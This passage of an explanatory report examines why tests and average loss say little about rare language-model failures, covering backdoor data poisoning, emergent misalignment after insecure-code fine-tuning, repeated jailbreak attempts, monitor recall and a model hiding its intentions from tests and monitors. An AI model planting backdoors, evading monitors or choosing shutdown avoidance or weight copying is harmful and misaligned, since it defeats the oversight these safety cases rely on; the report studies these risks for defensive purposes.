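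A network therefore resembles a gas when weights are disturbed at random, but not when someone chooses which weights to disturb. For a safety case, random damage to a few weights is a minor concern, while deliberate tampering or careless compression needs a separate argument.

### Which quantities are self-averaging?

A network can depend heavily on a few weights and still reach a predictable loss, if every successful training run develops a few such weights of its own. Physicists know a similar combination from spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In the simplest model, each of N spins sᵢ is either +1 or −1, and the energy is

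E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

with one term for each pair of spins. The couplings Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N. A positive coupling favours spins that match and a negative one favours spins that differ. No arrangement can satisfy them all, and the best arrangement differs from one sample to the next. Even so, the lowest energy per spin is close to −0.763 in every large sample.

The lowest energy per spin is self-averaging because no single coupling has much influence. Changing one coupling changes the lowest energy by at most the same amount. There are about N²/2 couplings, each with variance 1/N, so a standard inequality limits the variance of the lowest energy to N/2. The standard deviation of the lowest energy per spin is then at most 1/√(2N). For a million spins, this is 0.0007, or about 0.1% of the lowest energy per spin.

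Other quantities in the same model differ from sample to sample however large N is. One is the distribution of overlaps at low temperature. The overlap between two arrangements drawn at random from the same sample is the average of sᵢsᵢ′ over all the spins. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, that differed only in their seeds. In all three, the unusually large activations that super weights produce were concentrated in a few channels, the numbered positions in the list of values that passes between layers. But no two versions shared any of their top three channels. In the version whose training they followed closely, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

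The size of the activations changed more regularly. McClendon and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a model with 51 million weights. Stronger weight decay made the peak come earlier, and the peak's height was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that strength, so quadrupling weight decay would roughly halve the peak. The models were small, and very few seeds were tested. The change of channel is harmless in itself, because consistently renumbering a network's channels doesn't change the function it computes. But the number of these channels and the layer in which they first appear also varied with the seed.

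To find out whether a quantity is self-averaging, researchers have to train networks from several seeds at several sizes and see whether the spread between seeds shrinks as the networks grow. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues assembled such a set in *PolyPythias* (2025), with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was mostly very consistent, although a few runs were outliers. This is encouraging for loss and ordinary scores, but current models are far larger, and ten runs would probably miss a failure that affects one run in a hundred.

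A measured difference between seeds may also come from the limited number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test questions, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Most of the variation therefore came from the limited test. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation would remain with unlimited questions.

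So the real variation was ten times greater in the larger model, whereas a self-averaging quantity would have varied less. Two model sizes and one small task don't establish a trend, and fine-tuning was unstable for the larger BERT, but the result does show that a developer can't assume a bigger network will be steadier.

### Equal scores from different rules

Seeds can matter much more on unusual inputs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

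McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on syntax, with cases such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used syntax, while the worst did something close to comparing the words in the two sentences and ignoring their order. Both rules work well on the standard test, so its scores could not distinguish them.

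Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later found a trace of the difference in the weights of these copies. Along a straight line between two copies that used the same kind of rule, the loss stayed low. Between copies that used different kinds, it rose and then fell. Huang and Deng describe a theorem that all the best solutions of a sufficiently large network lie in one connected region. The two results are compatible because the region can curve, so a straight line between two points in it can pass through weights with higher loss. Connectedness is therefore weak evidence that two networks behave alike.

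In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called the general problem underspecification. Many solutions do equally well on the training set and its usual test, and details such as the seed determine which one training reaches. The researchers found examples in image recognition, medicine and language. In one, networks were equally accurate on eye photographs from the types of camera used in training but differed in accuracy on photographs from a new type.

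They also used an epidemic to show that fitting a model to past data may not determine its predictions. In the standard model, early case numbers grow as exp((β − γ)t), where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. Values of β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day therefore fit the early cases just as well as β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. The first pair predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 6%. More precise counts of the early cases would not distinguish the two pairs, but directly measuring how long people stay infected would.

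Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that AI safety needs the equivalent of that second measurement. They believe tests alone can't assure us that a network is safe, because two networks with equal loss can compute their answers differently and so behave differently on new inputs. They want a theory that connects patterns in the data to the structures inside a network, and those structures to its behaviour.

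They also explain why training might favour the wrong rule even when the data count against it. Their argument comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the probability of a region of weight settings after n examples is roughly proportional to exp(−F), with

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the loss of the best solution in the region and λ measures how complex that solution is. Suppose a simple, wrong rule competes with the intended rule, whose loss is lower by 0.001 per example but whose λ is higher by 50. The wrong rule remains more probable until 0.001n exceeds 50 ln n, at about 670,000 examples. Matter at a given temperature makes a similar trade-off between low energy and the number of available arrangements.

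Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the formula as a guide to what training may do. They also acknowledge the objection that a theory of internal structure may be out of reach. A better test was enough to expose the difference between the BERT copies. But McCoy and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for, and a safety case must also cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

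### A few documents among billions

Impurities affect a gas in proportion to their share. Replacing 250 molecules in a litre of nitrogen with argon would cause no detectable change in pressure. Developers have often assumed that training data works the same way, so that a few bad documents in a large enough collection would have no effect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using more clean data for larger models. According to Anthropic's account, 250 malicious documents were enough to implant the behaviour at every model size, while 100 were too few to do so reliably at any size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest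 model's training tokens, less than a twentieth of their share for the smallest model.

A plausible reason is that the clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. Adding more of it improves the model on clean text but gives the model almost no examples of responding normally to the trigger. It also shrinks the malicious documents' contribution to the average over all the data, but the model's response to the trigger depends on an average over the few documents that contain it.

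The hidden behaviour in these experiments was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or to more dangerous behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. Within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, however, the effect was highly regular and depended much more on the number of malicious documents than on their share of the data.

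Average damage does depend on the share of training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was approximately Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. If C and a were both 1, the share of malicious text in the largest backdoored model would raise perplexity by less than two parts in a million, which is too little for a developer to notice.

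The exponent helps show whether single examples matter. In a smooth model, a small amount of corruption, ε, shifts the weights in proportion to ε. Because loss is flat at its minimum, it rises in proportion to ε², so doubling the corruption quadruples the increase in loss. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They reproduced such exponents in a solvable model with heavy-tailed data, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of those examples makes a learner less vulnerable to corruption but loses some of that information.

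If the probability of an example larger than u falls as u^−q, the exponent in the model's law for average damage is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful from the start. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33. The law for average damage therefore depends on how a developer scales up. The theory does not cover hidden behaviours.

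### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training examples. In the best-known case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time. The original model gave almost no such answers.

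Several groups have tried to describe this change the way physicists describe a phase transition, with an order parameter. An order parameter is a macroscopic quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. In iron it is the magnetisation, which is zero above 770 °C and grows as the metal cools below that. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) wrote candidate order parameters for language models in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values, and had another language model grade the answers during fine-tuning. They then calculated how much of the total change in the fine-tuned model's output each candidate accounted for. The behaviour changed later in training than they would have predicted from the size of the gradient, a common warning sign.

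Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the transition inside the network. They produced broad misbehaviour by training a very small set of added weights, and found that the direction of the change in those weights turned abruptly at about the time the misbehaviour emerged. This suggests that one direction captures much of the change. If so, developers could monitor it as a macroscopic quantity.

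So far these order parameters describe a transition that researchers already knew how to produce. They don't predict which training sets will cause one, and such a prediction would be difficult. In their main control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on computer security, and the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. Because the assistant's code was the same in both sets, no statistic of the code alone could have predicted which model would become hostile.

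## What does a good average say about rare failures?

Even when developers can't predict which inputs will go wrong, they can measure a model's average failure rate. The average does limit how common severe failures can be. Mathematicians call this limit Markov's inequality. It applies to any quantity X that is never negative and has an average of m. Suppose X reaches or exceeds some level t in a share P of all cases. Those cases alone contribute at least tP to the average, and the other cases can't subtract anything, so m is at least tP. Therefore

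P(X ≥ t) ≤ m/t

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a language model produces a given unwanted behaviour when it samples its answer to that query at random. Suppose this probability averages 1 in 1,000 over the queries that users send. Then at most one query in 500 can have an elicitation probability of a half or more, and at most one in 1,000 can produce the behaviour every time.

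We can't conclude anything stronger from the average alone. One model might fail every time on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest, while another fails one time in 1,000 on every query. Both would produce about a million failures in a billion queries. The first is more useful to an attacker, who only has to find one bad query and can then reuse it.

A lower average reduces the number of failures only in proportion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people send language models billions of queries a day. With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, they expect one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.)

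Many safety tests also sample only one answer to each query, which can hide such failures. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge marked the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's lower figure suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

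### Rare inputs barely move the loss

Average loss is even less informative about rare failures. Researchers measure loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a model's loss on a token rises by 10 nats, the probability it gives to the right token falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for example from 90% to 0.004%. Suppose this happens on every token of one input in a million, and nothing else changes. If the inputs are of similar length, the average loss rises by 10 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00001 nats.

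The table compares this with errors from earlier in the report.

| Change or error | Size in nats |
|---|---|
| One input in a million gets worse by 10 nats | 0.00001 |
| Typical sampling error over ten million independent test tokens | 0.001 |
| An error of 0.2%, as in Marin's forecast, at a loss of about 2 | 0.004 |
| Difference between the two Chinchilla fits at Chinchilla's size | 0.053 |

A forecast as accurate as Marin's would miss the change even if it affected one input in 2,500. A developer could detect smaller changes by comparing two versions of a model on the same test text, since most of the sampling error would then cancel. But the text would have to include an affected input. A test of ten million tokens, or 10,000 inputs of a thousand tokens each, has only about a 1% chance of including an input of a kind that occurs once in a million.

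The change could also be much smaller than 0.00001 nats. If a model starts to comply with a dangerous request it used to refuse, the first word of its answer may be the only one that became much less predictable. In an answer of 500 tokens, that would make the effect on average loss another 500 times smaller.

### Why the bound for a gas does not help

The exponential bound that makes large pressure differences so improbable applies to an average over many molecules and doesn't limit what any one molecule does. At any moment, about 4 × 10¹⁶ molecules in the litre of gas have more than ten times the average energy. Engineers can ignore them because no single molecule can damage a steel wall.

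The same is true of a model that fails on each query independently with probability 0.1%. The probability that it fails on at least 0.2% of a million queries is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The probability that it fails on the next query is still 0.1%, and averaging over a trillion queries instead would not change that.

The exponential bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to e^(sX) instead of X. For the average of N independent parts with the same distribution, and any positive number s, this gives

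P(average ≥ a) ≤ (E[e^(sX)] / e^(sa))ᴺ

where E is the average over single parts. If a is above the mean and the tail of X is not too heavy, some value of s makes the fraction in brackets smaller than 1. Raising it to the power N then makes it tiny. For a single input N is 1, so the bound is only as small as the fraction itself.

Even that weaker bound requires the average of e^(sX), which depends mainly on the rarest and worst inputs. Suppose one input in a million has a loss of 30 nats. It adds 0.00003 to the average loss, but with s = 1 it adds about ten million to the average of e^(sX). Testers who never sampled such an input would estimate the average of e^(sX), and therefore the bound, far too low.

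### Guarantees that hold only on average

Statisticians can guarantee an average success rate without knowing anything about the shape of the distribution. In one method, split conformal prediction, they fit any prediction rule to half of the data. They then apply the rule to the other half, record the size of each error and find a distance that about 95% of the errors do not exceed. Each new prediction becomes an interval that extends this far on both sides of the rule's answer. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors, so the interval contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

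This guarantee holds on average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as no more than 5% of patients are that young.

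Earlier theorems had shown that no method can guarantee 95% accuracy for every individual patient under every possible distribution unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. Finite data cannot rule out a sudden change at one patient's exact combination of age, symptoms and history. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

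A strict enough average always gives this weaker guarantee. Suppose we allow an error rate of α in any subgroup that makes up a share δ of all cases, and the method errs on at most a share αδ of all cases. Even if every error falls in one such subgroup, the error rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. To guarantee 95% in every tenth of the population this way, the method has to be right 99.5% of the time overall, which usually means much wider intervals.

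Barber and colleagues proved that any method that gives the guarantee for every distribution must have intervals about as wide, on average, as those from this simple approach. The theorem assumes that every exact case has zero probability of recurring, which is a fair approximation for long prompts. A developer who knew only the overall failure rate would need it to be below 1 in a billion to ensure a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 within every group that makes up a millionth of all queries.

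Guarantees for subgroups become practical if someone lists the subgroups in advance or restricts them to a simple family. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can divide in every possible way. The family of groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary in d dimensions has VC dimension d + 1. They show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is again no better than the stricter average if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of data points. In 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, this result applies to flat boundaries for any data set of up to about 6,000 examples. Useful guarantees become possible with far more data than that.

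*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys other ways to weaken the guarantee. Some methods assume a particular form for the distribution of errors. Others give a guarantee for the training set actually drawn, but still average over the test cases. A developer could use such methods to certify a model on medical questions or on requests in Spanish. They would not cover the prompts an attacker looks for, which belong to groups that nobody had thought to define.

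### Rare errors close to ordinary inputs

Even very rare errors can lie close to typical inputs. Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but when the researchers searched for errors by following the gradient, they found some close to ordinary points.

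A short calculation shows how both results can be true. Take a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it nearly follows a bell curve. Suppose a network errs wherever the first coordinate is greater than some value t. The error rate is one in a million if t is 4.75 standard deviations, or 4.75/√d, which is about 0.21 in 500 dimensions.

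The first coordinate of a typical point is close to zero, so the point is only about 0.21 from an error, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart. All but one point in a million lie within about 0.43 of an error. In 50,000 dimensions, with the same error rate, the typical distance to an error would be 0.02. A classical theorem shows that no other error region of the same size would keep errors farther from most points than a cap like this one. A step from a typical point in a random direction will almost certainly miss the errors, but someone who can calculate the right direction will reach them in a short step.

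The same geometry helps to make a gas predictable. If the total energy of a gas is fixed, the momenta of its molecules correspond to a point on a sphere in a space with three dimensions for each molecule. Nearly all of that sphere lies close to any given equator, which is why a macroscopic quantity has almost the same value nearly everywhere on it. Microstates with strange properties are also close to ordinary ones, but nobody can coordinate changes to 10²² molecules to reach them, whereas anyone with access to a network's weights can calculate which changes to the input would push the network towards an error.

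The result means that a low error rate is no evidence that the errors are far away. It doesn't prove that every prompt to a language model is close to a bad one, because text is not spread evenly over a sphere and a user has to replace whole tokens instead of shifting each one slightly.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a model passes all n independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls below 5% when np is greater than ln 20, or about 3. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

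To show a failure rate below one in a billion, a tester needs three billion tests with no failures. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 billion in total. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that smaller samples reveal very little. If the probability of failure is far below 1/n, a tester who runs n tests will almost always see no failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The next section covers methods that try to estimate such probabilities from fewer samples.

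A large developer could run three billion tests, since a popular language model handles that many queries in a few days. Judging the answers would be harder. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, people would have to check 300,000 answers by hand. If the judge couldn't detect some kinds of failure, a clean record would not be evidence that those failures were rare.

Even this number of tests would be too small for the worst failures. Suppose a society will accept one catastrophe in 10,000 years from a model that answers a billion queries a day. The failure rate would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 10¹⁶ tests, or 30,000 years of queries at a billion a day. The number of queries per day cancels out, so showing by observation alone that an event happens less than once in T years of use takes the equivalent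 of 3T years of use without it.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models, when aircraft began to depend on software. The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner is fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

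In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that no statistical method could establish such a rate for software. They also considered a workaround, in which separate teams write versions of a program that check one another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

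To confirm that the failures were independent, testers would have to observe how often both versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. And in a 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives the probability of surviving another s hours:

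t / (t + s)

So a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand, but its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million. Anyone more confident than that must have had strong reasons before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including good development practice, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof, and concluded that none could justify the extremely low failure rates that people wanted to claim.

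### How conventional safety cases fill the gap

Nobody tests a pressure vessel billions of times either. Its safety case relies on a physical law that connects the tests engineers can do with the conditions they can't test. In a cylinder with thin walls, the stress in the steel is

stress = pr/w

where p is the pressure inside, r is the radius and w is the thickness of the wall. At ten times atmospheric pressure, a vessel with a radius of half a metre and a wall one centimetre thick has a stress of about 50 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250, so the vessel has a margin of five.

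The law makes a single test much more informative. Stress rises in proportion to pressure, so a vessel that holds at 15 atmospheres should also hold at any lower pressure, and engineers don't have to test each one. They still need to inspect the vessel, because corrosion and repeated loading weaken steel over time. The margin also means that they don't need to know the exact shape of the tail, because whether the steel's strength follows a bell curve or has a heavier tail matters less when the load is only a fifth of what the steel can bear.

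There is no known law of this kind for language models. A model may resist a clever attack but fail against a clumsy one. Lexin Zhou and colleagues also found that a model that solves a hard problem may fail on an easy one. Developers can add a kind of margin, for example by testing with stronger attacks than they expect. But they can't calculate how much safer this makes the model in ordinary use, because prompts have no known measure comparable to stress in steel.

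### What developers now propose

Developers have started to use the language of safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Ideally, OpenAI wants the documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

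According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. They mostly describe practices. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep records that nobody can alter, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also set thresholds that would block a run, but the article gives no figures for these.

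OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with "high recall", meaning the monitor should catch a large share of misaligned actions. Developers could measure this by planting examples of bad behaviour. If the monitor caught all of 300 planted examples, they could use the rule of three to estimate that its miss rate was below 3/300, or 1%, for behaviour of that kind. The estimate would not apply to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

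In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would greatly improve on current practice. By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, the company judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can access.

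The same document describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. This is sound engineering, but the benefit depends on how often the layers fail together, as it does with separate versions of a program. A model that could detect when it was being tested might pass its alignment tests and also hide its intentions from a monitor. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it was.

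OpenAI also states its standard for release in words. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability, the lower of its two levels of concern. That wording may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework. None of these standards, as OpenAI words them, includes a maximum failure rate. A safety case doesn't strictly need one, since it only has to show that a system is acceptably safe. Without a number, though, nobody can calculate how many tests would be enough or say that a given result falls short.

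The proposal closest to a numerical limit uses average loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which is calculated from average loss, together with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. It may still be useful as a rough measure of ability. But if the loss on one input in a million rose by 10 nats, perplexity would rise by only 0.001%. A limit of this kind could therefore help to decide which models need a safety case, but it wouldn't provide evidence that any of them is safe.

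## Can rare failures have predictable laws of their own?

Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take billions of tests. But engineers in other fields estimate the size of events nobody has seen. The Netherlands designs some of its sea defences for a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years, using tide records that cover little more than a century. Its engineers fit a curve to the highest surges on record and extend it. AI developers could do something similar if a language model's worst failures worsen at a regular rate as the number of queries grows.

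### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures in Anthropic's Claude models. They use each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query causes a failure. This can be above zero even if every answer so far has been a refusal.

They convert each p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

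For p = 10⁻⁶, −ln p is 13.8 and the score is −2.63. For p = 1/2, the score is 0.37. Every score corresponds to a probability below 1, so forecasting the score can't produce an impossible probability.

Next they rank the test queries. Let S be the share of queries with a score of s or more, so that S is 1/100 for the tenth-highest of 1,000 queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

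ln S = a s + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The worst of n queries should be about as rare as 1 in n. Setting S = 1/n gives −ln n = a s + b, and therefore

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In terms of the probability itself, −ln p(n) = e^(b/a) n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln p falls as a power of n. (The paper prints the formula for s(n) with the sign of b reversed. This must be a slip, because it doesn't follow from the equation before it.)

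Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest p is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the line passes through both. −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2 between them, a factor of 1.5. The line predicts that each further tenfold increase in queries will divide −ln p by 1.5 again. The last column of the table uses a different assumption, explained below.

| Worst query in a set of | −ln p on the line | p on the line | p if the scores follow a bell curve |
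|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the line predicts that one query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour 1.7% of the time, and one in a billion nearly half the time.

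Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. It describes how the highest of many values is distributed, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is close to a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with scaling laws for loss. Taking the worst of more and more queries is a kind of optimisation, like training for longer, and training lowers the loss as a power of the compute. The analogy makes the Gumbel shape plausible but doesn't prove it.

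Even if the highest score approaches a Gumbel distribution, the line may soon bend. The maximum of many values drawn from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but for a bell curve ln S bends steadily downwards, so a straight line through two points overestimates S beyond them. The last column of the table shows the probabilities for a bell curve that passes through the same two points. At 10,000 queries, the two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, but at a billion the line gives 45% and the bell curve 14%.

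Fitting only ten points adds uncertainty. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of how fast the scores rise would have a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, changing the estimate by up to one standard error either way puts the worst of 100,000 queries between 0.5% and 4%, and the worst of a billion between 17% and 69%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

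Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For most tests, they defined the unwanted behaviour as producing one particular sentence containing harmful information. They could calculate p for that sentence from the model's token probabilities, without sampling answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then compared its forecast with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

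Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both of these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

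The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test, using their mean and standard deviation, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The bell curve did worst at predicting the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, where it was typically off by a factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the straight line. The worst queries in a small test were a fair guide to the worst in a larger one, and a better guide than the ordinary queries were.

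A smaller experiment used a more realistic definition of failure. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of harmful information. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its own use. Each question offered a choice between two actions, one of which would let the model gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer that action, the forecast for the worst prompt in the larger set was off by 14 percentage points on average, slightly better than the bell curve's 18.

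In these experiments, the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of queries are only a little further along a logarithmic graph, but the errors calculated above also grow as we extrapolate further along that graph. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if users change their queries in response to the model's answers.

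### When someone keeps trying

The worst queries have the highest elicitation probabilities, but low probabilities also matter when an attacker wants an answer to one particular request and can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, or about e^(−pk). With p at 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.005% after 1,000.

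Success rates rise much more slowly for a whole set of requests than for a single request. Two groups of researchers, one studying mathematics problems and the other attempts to get round models' safety training, found that −ln(average success rate) falls as a power of k, the number of attempts. Once most requests have succeeded, this quantity is nearly equal to the share that still fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an exponential law for each request can become a power law for the set.

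After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded, and nearly all those with p well below 1/k have not. The share that still resist is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. If the density of requests near p = 0 is C p^(b−1), where C and b are constants, averaging over them gives

∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of requests that still resist. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero.

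Nuclear engineers use a similar law. Each radioactive isotope in spent fuel decays exponentially, but the activity of the whole mixture falls roughly as a power of time, because the short-lived isotopes disappear first. The law is accurate enough for planning how to cool the fuel.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both parts of the explanation on existing data from 128 mathematics problems attempted by small Pythia models and 159 harmful prompts given to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. The success rate on each problem or prompt followed the exponential law. The averages followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B, whose resistance fell faster than any power law. The lack of a power law was a sign of a less safe model in this case, because attackers had succeeded on every prompt within the allowed attempts, leaving no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average's decline.

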